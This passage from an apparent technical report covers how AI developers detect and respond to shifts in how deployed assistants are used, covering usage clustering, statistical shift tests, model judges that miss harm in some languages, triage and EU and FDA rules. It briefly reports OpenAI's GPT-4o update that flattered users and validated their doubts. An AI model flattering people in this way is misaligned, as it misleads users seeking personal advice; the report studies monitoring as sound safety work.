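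The pilot was also poorly suited to detecting new or rare uses. It excluded business and API customers, so it would have missed the pesticide app. Each study had its own sample and time window, and the programme did not support studies that follow use over time, though METR's window included a model release, so METR could compare use before and after the release. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters it reviewed. It shared most evidence of misuse but withheld descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards.

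### Retention and data protection law

Deleting conversations limits how far back a developer can look. Suppose a developer deletes conversations after 30 days and creates a category for pesticide questions on day 100. It can count those questions back to day 70, but it cannot tell whether people asked them earlier. Deletion by users can also bias the remaining sample, because people may be more likely to delete sensitive conversations.

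Zero-retention contracts leave a larger gap. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such contracts even from Clio's safety investigations. If these customers sent 15 per cent of a developer's requests, and all of those requests were about pesticides, a search of the other 85 per cent could find no pesticide questions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a developer to have a legal basis for analysing stored conversations that contain data about identifiable people. The developer can often argue that safety monitoring serves its "legitimate interests", but it must show that the analysis is necessary and that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Analysing health information needs a further justification, which affects developers trying to identify users in a mental health crisis. The regulation also restricts using data for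 new purposes and collecting more data, or keeping it longer, than necessary.

The GDPR does not cover anonymous results, but it does cover the personal conversations that software uses to produce them. Removing names alone does not make results anonymous. Anthropic assesses its releases against three criteria in draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board: a reader should not be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific about them. Anthropic also uses the UK regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who uses any public source to identify someone.

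### Rare groups and who can see them

People in small groups are easy to identify, so a minimum cluster size protects their privacy, but it also hides the groups that a safety team may most need to notice. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 250,000 messages would contain about 25 of them, too few to meet a minimum cluster size of 50. OpenAI could estimate their prevalence because it had decided to look for them and had written a definition. A developer can publish a noisy count of a known category with little loss, but it must first discover that the category exists.

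Anthropic deals with this by running Clio in two ways. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, research runs have minimum sizes and give employees no access to raw conversations. Results from safety runs can be linked to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff can see them. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs also omit the minimum sizes and the automated privacy check.

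This division is sensible because the people who have to act on a dangerous new use can find it without exposing its users to everyone else. But privacy in the safety runs then depends heavily on how well the company controls access. Outside researchers also get the version most likely to omit rare uses, so they cannot check whether the company has overlooked one.

A developer could reduce this problem by publishing how many clusters fell below its minimum and what share of conversations they contained. An outside auditor could then read a random sample of those clusters inside the developer's secure environment and report only how many concerned uses the safety assessment had not covered.

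## Deciding whether a shift matters for safety

The size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect on safety. In the comparisons by Seegmiller and Preum, the smallest shift, between user groups, had about twice the loss rate of the shift over time. Tests on inputs have this weakness because they don't measure how well the model performs, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out. To find out whether a shift is harmful, a developer has to estimate how often the replies are unsafe, usually with few or no human judgements.

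### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that you cannot work out a model's accuracy on new inputs without their correct labels, even if you know everything else about them and everything about the old inputs and their labels, unless a further assumption fixes P(y|x), the relation between inputs and correct labels.

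In the earlier pneumonia example, the share of patients who cough rises from 26 to 44 per cent. A model that learned the old figures predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone, because even among coughing patients only 31 per cent had it. If a cough still indicates what it used to (covariate shift), the model now misdiagnoses 15 per cent of patients. If pneumonia has become more common but causes the same symptoms as before (label shift), it misdiagnoses 40 per cent. The records of who coughs are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which error rate applies. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

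Leest and colleagues measured how much error a wrong assumption causes in performance estimates for a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. They compared two standard methods. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, and assumes that P(y|x) has not changed. Optimal transport pairs each new input with an old one and gives it the old one's label, which assumes that the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes did not. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

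| What really changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded active customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption held. When the two changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming performance had not changed. A developer who reports an estimate made without labels should therefore state the assumption behind it.

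### Confidence as a substitute for labels

Garg and colleagues also proposed a simple estimate called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled inputs wrong. The developer finds the confidence level that 100 of the 1,000 inputs fall below, say 0.72. If 180 of 1,000 new inputs fall below 0.72, the estimated error rate is 18 per cent. The method assumes that the share of inputs below the threshold still matches the share of mistakes.

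This often worked well. The estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points on Amazon reviews and 0.8 on natural variations of ImageNet photographs. They were much less accurate on photographs from new subgroups of familiar classes. In four such tests, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 for familiar subgroups, and the rival methods did even worse.

The method is weakest on new subgroups, such as the farm workers. An assistant that writes free text also has no single confidence score to which a developer could apply a threshold. The developer could ask the assistant how sure it is, but if it confidently gives the dilution for a different product, the estimate will count that answer as correct.

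### Disagreement between models

Another approach looks for inputs on which the training data doesn't settle the answer. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data and disagree with it on a batch of new inputs. If the new inputs resemble the training data, the extra classifiers can't disagree much without getting the training data wrong. To measure normal disagreement, the researchers repeat this 100 times on familiar inputs. The test raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of those results.

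Agreement on the training data must take priority over disagreement on the new inputs, so the researchers give each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs. Disagreeing on all m inputs then counts for less than agreeing on one more training example.

The test can detect a shift from very few inputs. With ten tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, it detected the shift 97 per cent of the time, while the classifier two-sample test detected it 11 per cent of the time. With ten heart patients from other hospitals, a version based on entropy detected the shift 45 per cent of the time, and with 50 it detected it every time. But Ginsberg and colleagues chose shifts known to reduce accuracy, so these results don't show how often the test would flag a harmless shift. The test also assumes that P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed.

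Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present D3M, a monitoring method designed to avoid alarms over harmless shifts. It needs neither retraining nor the training data once the model is in use. They build the model with a final layer that represents a range of plausible classifiers. The monitor draws many classifiers from that range, records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's usual answer, and compares it with the rates for familiar data. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, D3M flags harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, and they report few false alarms on hospital records and images. One weakness is that classifiers that differ only in their last layer mostly agree, so the researchers add randomness to the predictions to get enough variety.

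A developer could imitate this by asking several language models the farm workers' questions. If the models disagreed, that would be a good reason to have an expert read the answers. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that the answers are safe, because the models may have learned the same wrong dilution from the same web pages.

### Testing the error rate as labels arrive

With some labels, the developer can drop most of these assumptions. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test directly whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance. Their alarm goes off when

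L_t > U + ε,

where U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the original tests, ε is the tolerance, and L_t is a lower confidence bound on the error rate in use after t labels. L_t stays valid however often someone checks it. If U and L_t each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. This holds for any kind of shift, and the labels can arrive late.

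A simplified version for the pesticide questions shows how many labels this takes. The assessment's upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is 0.3 per cent. If the developer tolerates one percentage point more, the limit is 1.3 per cent. Reviewers label random pesticide conversations one at a time, and a running score starts at 1. Each unsafe answer multiplies the score by 0.10/0.013, or 7.7, and each safe answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.987, or 0.91. Each ratio compares how likely that result is if 10 per cent of answers are unsafe with how likely it is if 1.3 per cent are.

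The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20, because the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever getting that high if the true rate is no higher than the limit. Three unsafe answers among the first 36 are enough to set it off. If one answer in ten is unsafe, the alarm takes roughly 30 labels on average, or three days of the farm workers' original traffic. If the true rate is 3 per cent, it takes about 400 labels, even with a score designed for that rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same general pattern, that smaller rises in the error rate take longer to detect.

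*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test for cases where no labels arrive after release. The method trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, then uses labelled data to choose a threshold above which a predicted error counts as high. After release, the monitor tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the threshold. The second model only needs to rank inputs roughly by error size, which is easier than predicting each error accurately.

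In experiments on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health data, the second models explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in errors, but they still picked out between 40 and 90 per cent of the high-error cases. Usually no more than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on false flags being no more common in use than in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations. Their set-up may have helped keep the violations small. They created weak spots by removing some groups from the first model's training data, but the second model seems to have learned from data that still included those groups. By contrast, there would be no labelled examples of the assistant's mistakes on pesticides before the farm workers started using it.

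### Combining a few labels with many model scores

A developer can often afford a few human labels and a much larger number of scores from a model judge, a language model that rates each reply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. At each step, people label n inputs and the judge scores those same inputs along with N others. Let h be the human result for a reply (1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one) and g the judge's result. The estimated error rate is

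R = (η/N) Σ gⱼ + (1/n) Σ hᵢ − (η/n) Σ gᵢ,

where j runs over the N inputs without human labels and i over the n inputs with them. With η = 1, this is the judge's rate on the large batch plus a correction, which is the difference between the human and judge rates on the small one. If the judge flags too many replies, it should do so in both batches, and the error cancels on average.

The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that both batches are random samples of the same traffic. The judge's quality affects only the precision. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and the best value is

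η* = Cov(h, g) / [(1 + n/N) Var(g)].

If the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones, the covariance is zero and the judge's scores drop out of the formula. The developer has to calculate η from earlier data, because choosing it from the current batch could bias the result. The monitor then averages R over all steps so far, computes a lower bound on the average and raises an alarm using the same rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

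Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions on medicine, general knowledge and social situations. Each step supplied one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 they mixed in questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only human labels raised one at about step 530. The combined method therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220, a modest gain that required more than 3,000 extra model scores.

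A stronger scoring model helped more. The table gives the average step at which the alarm went off.

| Model that supplied the extra labels | Fixed weight (η = 1) | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The extra scores cut the delay by about a third with GPT-4.1 and an adjusted weight, but saved almost no time with the weakest model and a fixed weight. In a separate test on images, a method that used no labels after release never raised an alarm, even though the error rate had passed the limit.

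These results probably make the method look slightly better than it would be at monitoring an assistant. The questions had known answers, so the scoring model only had to answer them itself, whereas a judge of pesticide advice has to recognise what is dangerous. The researchers' default setting also allowed a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

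The test tracks the average since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose 0.2 per cent of replies are unsafe for 300 days and 1 per cent after that. With a limit of 0.3 per cent, the average takes another 43 days to reach the limit, even if the developer measures it perfectly. A developer should therefore start a separate monitor for each new use when it first appears.

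### An example with 200 labels and 20,000 scores

Suppose the farm workers' app has grown to 1,000 conversations a day. Over about three weeks, the developer collects 20,000 conversations for the judge to score. The developer also collects another 200, chosen at random, for the judge and human experts to score separately. The numbers here are invented.

The experts call 20 of the 200 conversations unsafe, or 10 per cent. The judge flags 16 of those 20 and six that the experts call safe, for a total of 22, or 11 per cent. It flags 2,000 of the other 20,000 conversations, or 10 per cent. With η = 1, the combined estimate is 10 + 10 − 11, or 9 per cent. The formula gives a best weight of about 0.76, which the developer might have chosen from an earlier batch.

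| Evidence | Unsafe answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels | 10% | 5.8–14.2% |
| 20,000 judge scores, uncorrected | 10% | 9.6–10.4% |
| Both, η = 1 | 9% | 5.9–12.1% |
| Both, η = 0.76 | 9.2% | 6.4–12.1% |

With the better weight, the judge narrows the interval by about a third, to the width that roughly 430 human labels would give. It can't do much more than that, because only 200 labels are available to measure the judge's own errors. Scoring two million conversations instead of 20,000 would make almost no difference. (These intervals are for a single check, and repeated checks need wider ones.)

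The uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, but it measures how often the judge flags answers. That equals how often answers are unsafe only if the number of safe answers the judge flags matches the number of unsafe answers it misses. Every interval lies far above the assessment's bound of 0.3 per cent, so in this case the 200 human labels alone would have settled the question.

### A judge that is worse in Portuguese

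Suppose the figures above came from English conversations and the judge misses more unsafe answers in Portuguese, where the true unsafe rate is still 10 per cent. In 200 labelled Portuguese conversations, the judge flags eight of the 20 unsafe answers and four safe ones, or 6 per cent of the total. It also flags 6 per cent of the 20,000 unlabelled ones. The corrected estimate of the unsafe rate depends on whether the developer adjusts the judge's 6 per cent using the English or the Portuguese labels.

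| Correction | Unsafe answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5.7–6.3% |
| 200 English labels, η = 1 | 5% | 1.9–8.1% |
| 200 Portuguese labels, η = 1 | 10% | 6.1–13.9% |
| 200 Portuguese labels, η = 0.60 | 10% | 6.3–13.7% |

Correcting the estimate with the English labels makes it worse. The judge flagged slightly too many answers in English, so the correction subtracts one percentage point when it should add four. The interval then excludes the true rate, and the developer couldn't tell this from the calculation. The Portuguese labels remove the bias, but with them the judge narrows the interval only slightly compared with human labels alone. A judge that did well in the original safety tests therefore can't replace human labels from the new group.

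A judge of this kind can also make a service look safer as it moves outside its assessment. Suppose 10 per cent of answers are unsafe in both languages, but the judge flags 11 per cent in English and 6 per cent in Portuguese. If Portuguese grows from a tenth of traffic to half, the share of all answers flagged falls from 10.5 to 8.5 per cent, even though the answers are no safer. If the judge instead flagged harmless Portuguese answers more often than harmless English ones, it would violate the assumption of Amoukou and colleagues and cause false alarms.

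The developer can reduce the problem by reporting the judge's results separately for each language and subject, and by setting aside some human labels for every new group. The reviewers need to know the subject as well as the language, because the formula treats their labels as correct. If they don't recognise a dangerous mixture, the estimate will include their mistake.

### Average quality and rare severe harm

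The methods so far estimate how often something goes wrong. They work well for common faults, but severe harm may be too rare to appear in a small sample. If experts read 200 random conversations and find no answer that could seriously injure someone, the calculation behind the assessment's 0.3 per cent bound gives an upper limit of about 1.5 per cent on the rate of such answers. At 1,000 conversations a day, that would allow up to about 15 dangerous answers a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, experts would have to read about 30,000 conversations and find no dangerous answers.

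An average quality score can completely hide an increase in rare, severe harm. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises its average rating from 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5 because its answers are clearer, but the share of answers that could poison someone rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even if every dangerous answer got the minimum score, the extra ones would lower the average by only about 0.003. The developer therefore has to count severe harm separately and set a separate limit for it.

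A judge can also choose which conversations people read. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of dangerous answers and 1 per cent of all others. It would then flag about 200 of 20,000 conversations. If experts read all 200 and find nothing dangerous, the rate of dangerous answers is probably below 3/(20,000 × 0.8), or about 1 in 5,300. Finding nothing dangerous in 200 randomly chosen conversations would only show that the rate is probably below about 1 in 67.

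However, this result assumes that the judge catches 80 per cent of dangerous answers. If it catches only 20 per cent in Portuguese, the limit rises to about 1 in 1,300. Random sampling turns up too few dangerous answers to measure the judge's true detection rate. The developer can instead have experts write dangerous answers, mix them with ordinary conversations and count how many of them the judge flags. This measures the detection rate only for the kinds of danger that the experts thought of.

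### An order for triage

A developer with dozens of alarms can't collect 200 expert labels for each, but can rank the alarms by asking four questions. The developer can start answering all four before any labels arrive.

1. **Does the new use touch a claim in the assessment?** Someone can usually answer this in minutes from the table of covered conditions. Year-end spreadsheet questions don't, because the tests covered them. Their growth can still raise the overall unsafe rate if spreadsheet answers are riskier than most, but the developer can calculate that from results it already has. If 0.6 per cent of spreadsheet answers and 0.1 per cent of others are unsafe, a rise in spreadsheet use from 10 to 15 per cent moves the overall rate from 0.15 to 0.175 per cent.
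2. **How severe is the worst plausible outcome?** This calls for someone who knows the subject, not for more data. Business letters in Portuguese are as far outside the tested languages as pesticide questions, but the worst likely result is an embarrassing letter.
3. **Do the existing safeguards work on it?** The developer can write 50 dangerous requests of the new kind and see how many its filters stop. If they stop 45 of 50 in English and 15 of 50 in Portuguese, the new use has much less protection than the assessment assumed.
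4. **How fast is it growing?** Growth shows how soon the developer needs an answer.

Growth comes last, even though it is the easiest to measure, because it doesn't show how dangerous a use is. Severity should also outweigh the estimated error rate when the two conflict, so a 0.1 per cent rate of poisonings should be dealt with urgently, ahead of a 10 per cent rate of clumsy letters.

The pesticide questions come first in this order because they affect several claims, could lead to injuries and get past most of the filters. If they double every week from ten conversations a day, and expert labels take three weeks to arrive, there will be 80 a day before the developer has its first estimate. Until then, the developer has to decide what to do based only on severity and the filter test.

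## Acting on a detected shift

The developer of the invented assistant has put the pesticide questions at the top of its list, but expert labels will take weeks and this use is growing. Its options range from monitoring the number of these questions to withdrawing a feature. The choice depends mostly on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how many people would lose something useful.

### Responses in order of cost

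| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | The worst plausible answer is a nuisance | Staff time to read a regular sample |
| Test the new use | The use is outside the covered conditions and likely to last | Experts' time, and users' exposure while they work |
| Add a safeguard | The danger lies in a few recognisable kinds of request | Wrong refusals for other users |
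| Restrict scope for a customer, language or tool | A wrong answer could injure someone, and the developer can single out the traffic | Some people lose a useful service |
| Withdraw a feature | The possible harm is severe and nothing narrower would prevent it | Everyone loses the feature |
| Revise the safety case | The use will stay, or it has made a claim in the case false | New tests, a new argument and a new approval |

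The developer can combine these responses and doesn't have to try the easiest ones first. The response in the first row, "log and watch", suits a shift toward business letters in Portuguese, provided that someone sets a date or a count at which to look again, because otherwise people soon stop watching.

A safeguard for the pesticide questions might make the assistant refer users to the product label for every dose. It would need separate testing in Portuguese, because the existing filters stopped only 15 of 50 dangerous requests in that language. A restriction works best when it covers the whole group and few other people. Limiting the app's account would reach all the farm workers, whereas blocking Portuguese would cut off every other Portuguese speaker and miss any farm worker who writes in English. Withdrawing a feature would make sense if the danger came from a tool that orders chemicals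 for the user.

A developer can narrow the safety case in an afternoon by adding a sentence such as "this assessment does not cover agricultural chemicals." This protects no one unless the developer also stops the assistant from giving advice about those chemicals.

A wider revision can leave parts of the assessment unchanged. In the framework that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose for robots, engineers sort the claims that a change might affect into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then rank the invalid and uncertain claims by how critical they are to safety and how much effort new evidence would take, and choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each. For the assistant, the claim that users write in English is now invalid, and the claim that filters stop dangerous requests is uncertain. The claim about filters should be checked first because it is critical to safety and easy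 to check with another batch of test requests.

### Testing first or restricting first

Suppose the developer notices the pesticide questions only when they reach 1 in 5,000 conversations, or 200 a day. They double every two weeks, and testing takes four weeks. By the time the results arrive there are 800 a day, or 1 in 1,250. The number of conversations in between is

200 × (14/ln 2) × (2² − 1) ≈ 12,100.

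If each user has two conversations a week, the service has about 700 of these users at the start of testing and 2,800 at the end. Blocking pesticide questions immediately would take a service away from the first 700 and deny it to another 2,100 who would have joined. Continuing to answer the questions would expose all 2,800 to unassessed answers. If the tests eventually show that 10 per cent of answers are unsafe, someone who used the service throughout testing would have had eight conversations and a 57 per cent chance of at least one unsafe answer, assuming the answers are independent.

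The developer also has options between these two. It could cap the app at 200 pesticide conversations a day, which would mostly affect newcomers, or refuse only questions about doses and mixtures. The table is based on the assumptions that questions about doses and mixtures account for 40 per cent of the conversations and 80 per cent of the unsafe answers, and that each restriction works perfectly.

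| Response during the four weeks | Conversations refused | Safe answers lost | Unsafe answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first, no restriction | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Cap at 200 a day | 6,500 | 5,900 | 560 |
| Refuse doses and mixtures | 4,800 | 3,900 | 240 |
| Refuse all pesticide questions | 12,100 | 10,900 | 0 |

Refusing to give doses and mixtures is better than the cap in every respect. This conclusion depends on a guess about where the danger is, but an expert could check the guess in a day or two by reading 50 conversations.

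To choose between a full block and no restriction, let p be the share of unsafe answers, H the harm from an unsafe answer and B the benefit of a safe one. A full block is better when

H/B > (1 − p)/p.

At p = 10 per cent, an unsafe answer has to be more than nine times as bad as a safe one is good to justify restriction. At 0.3 per cent, it has to be more than 332 times as bad. The developer doesn't yet know p, so it has to rely mainly on severity. The harm from a clumsy business letter is unlikely to be even nine times the benefit of a good one. The harm from a poisoning could easily be more than 332 times the benefit of a safe answer, so for pesticides some restriction before testing seems right.

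The calculation also assumes that people who lose access to the assistant don't get bad advice elsewhere. If they guessed their doses instead and were wrong 15 per cent of the time, a full block would lead to about 1,800 unsafe mixtures, compared with 1,200 with no restriction. When the assistant refuses, it should therefore tell people where to find the right dose.

How the developer enforces a block can matter more than the decision to impose one. The pesticide classifier described earlier wrongly flags 1 per cent of other conversations. If the developer used it to refuse requests across the whole service, it would block about 280,000 unrelated conversations in four weeks, 23 times the number the farm workers have in that time. The developer should apply the classifier only to the app's account.

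Any restriction also needs an end date or a test result that lifts it. Otherwise the farm workers may lose the service permanently because nobody is responsible for restoring it.

### Fixing triggers and owners before launch

Halving testing to two weeks would reduce the conversations during that period from 12,100 to about 4,000, but noticing the use earlier would help much more. If the developer's limit of 50 conversations a week on a dangerous untested topic had worked when there were ten a day, there would have been only about 600 during the four weeks of testing.

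A restriction at that point would have affected about 35 people. By the time there are 2,800, the app company may have a contract and the developer's sales staff may be counting on the revenue. Someone will argue that the limit was always too strict, and it will be hard to tell whether they are right or just have something to lose. Setting the limit before launch means people choose it before they know whom it will inconvenience.

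A trigger needs a threshold, a person responsible for responding, a deadline, and a default action if that person doesn't decide in time. For the pesticide questions, the developer could write down that the head of safety must decide on a response within five working days of the 51st conversation in a week, and that the assistant will stop giving doses through that account if the deadline passes without a decision. The default is needed because the head of safety may be on holiday or may prefer not to decide.

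Designers can also fix the response in advance for some systems. The nuclear inspection robot that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe has two radiation limits. Above the first it slows down, and above the second it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both cases it ignores instructions from its operators. This suits a robot that can measure radiation directly and is usually safe when it stops.

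For an assistant, a fully automatic response to a detected shift would often be a mistake. A count can exceed its limit because of a faulty language identifier or one customer's software test. Even a real breach can require judgement. In Denney and Pai's example of a taxiing aircraft, the backup breached its safety performance indicator, but the overall risk stayed in the same category, and they suggest that the change behind the failures may be acceptably safe.

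Denney and Pai's example also shows the danger of judging each breach separately. Operators next let the aircraft stray further from the centreline before the emergency brake acts. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises to 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the approved level and above the target, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. They call this practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margin through an operator's own choices, and distinguish it from a change in the environment.

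The developer could do the same by raising its limit from 50 conversations a week to 200 because reviewers are overloaded, and later to 500. It should therefore record each exception with its reason and compare the total effect with the original assessment. A sensible compromise is to require a review with a fixed owner, deadline and default, but let the owner choose a response before the deadline.

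### Why an assistant cannot pull over

An automated vehicle that leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in, must hand over to a person or stop somewhere safe. The vehicle can measure many of these conditions during the journey, and a stationary car is usually safer than one driving outside them. Stopping also inconveniences few people apart from the passengers.

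A general assistant lacks most of these advantages. It often cannot tell that it has left the conditions its assessment covered, as the unreliable refusals in *OffTopicEval* suggest. Some changes also cannot be seen in any single conversation. Each spreadsheet question looks ordinary, even when a doubling of such questions has pushed the overall rate of unsafe answers too high.

Refusing to answer or stopping a task is not a reliable safe state either. A farm worker with pesticide in their eyes needs to be told immediately to rinse them with water. An agent that stops halfway through paying a list of suppliers may leave some unpaid, and whoever restarts it may pay others twice. A driver can sometimes take over from an automated car, but an assistant's user may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

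Stopping the assistant at every untested use would also be too broad a response. The classifier in the weekly routine described earlier could not confidently place 2 per cent of conversations. If the assistant stopped whenever this happened, it would turn away 20,000 conversations a day, most of them probably harmless. This would defeat much of the purpose of general assistants, which companies sell partly because customers find uses that nobody planned.

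The nearest substitutes are fallbacks specific to the task. An assistant asked about pesticides can give basic first-aid advice, refer the user to the label and decline to calculate a dose. A developer can require an agent to save its progress and ask a person before any step it can't undo. The developer has to test each fallback separately, since one that is safe for questions about pesticides may be useless for someone in a mental health crisis.

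### Documented responses

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025, describes a change in use that the company had missed. On 25 April, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work but would now become a larger part of it.

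The model changed as well as its use, so this is not a pure case of input drift. But the change in use probably made the fault more serious, since flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone formatting a spreadsheet. OpenAI gave no figures for the growth in personal advice, so outsiders can't work out how long the company took to notice it.

The account also supports leaving room for judgement. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and its release checks included no test for sycophancy. Afterwards it promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the measurements look good. Later that year, it introduced new safety tests alongside its October estimates of users in distress. In the terms of the table above,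 OpenAI withdrew a model update, tested a new use and revised its assessment.

A company can phase in a restriction when people have come to depend on a service. For example, in October 2025 Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November, with an initial limit of two hours a day. The company already knew that teenagers used its service, and it was already facing lawsuits and questions from regulators.

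### The EU Code of Practice

These companies largely chose their own triggers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by naming a change in use as a possible reason to reassess a model. Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter for the European Commission, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can withdraw their signatures at any time.

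Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This list is similar to the table of covered conditions described earlier. After release, the signatory monitors the model, partly to learn whether the report needs updating. Suggested methods include privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and watching public forums for patterns of use.

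The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's use or in the systems that include it. The Code lists changes in capabilities or propensities separately, and these would cover an agent that starts misusing its tools on familiar tasks. The update requires a full risk assessment, although the signatory can reuse the parts that still hold. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.

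A change in use alone can therefore trigger a reassessment. The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to act after becoming aware of the grounds for an update, whereas if it deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the new version. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, its tools and access) haven't changed. This exemption applies even if people are using the model quite differently, so the company still has to notice the change in use itself.

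The deadline is firmer after an injury. A signatory that learns its model led to serious harm to someone's health must send an initial report within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death. For the farm workers, this fixed deadline would start only after someone had been hurt.

The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for managing these risks. A company can meet this requirement by, among other things, having an executive monitor how it manages them, provided that executive isn't also responsible for research or products. This would keep the decision about the pesticide app away from whoever has to meet the app's sales target.

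The chapter applies only to "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The drafters also regard these risks as specific to frontier capabilities. Wrong dilutions for 2,800 farm workers would be serious but probably wouldn't qualify as a systemic risk.

### Article 72 and its dates

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and to use the data to check that it still complies with the Act. Providers can get some of the data from deployers, and they must base the monitoring on a written plan.

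Article 72 does not require any specific action when a system's use changes. A good monitoring plan would cover such changes, because a system may stop complying when its users or tasks change. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for these plans, and could use them to ask for measurements of use.

Article 72 of the Act appears to apply formally already, but not to bind anyone in practice yet. The Act's general application date, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, was 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides about the draft, explains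 that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect before then. The same reasoning appears to hold for the final version.

The Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A new group of users alone would not bring a system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their designs change.

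A deliberate change of purpose has clearer consequences. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the duties of its provider. An employer that turned the office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on these duties once this postponed part of the Act applies.

The same article covers companies that "substantially modify" a system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on that term. Neither route fits the pesticide app well. Farm workers found a new use for a general messaging product, so no company deliberately changed its purpose. Pesticide advice also does not appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

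### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI-enabled devices before manufacturers make them. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For example, a maker of software that reads scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner.

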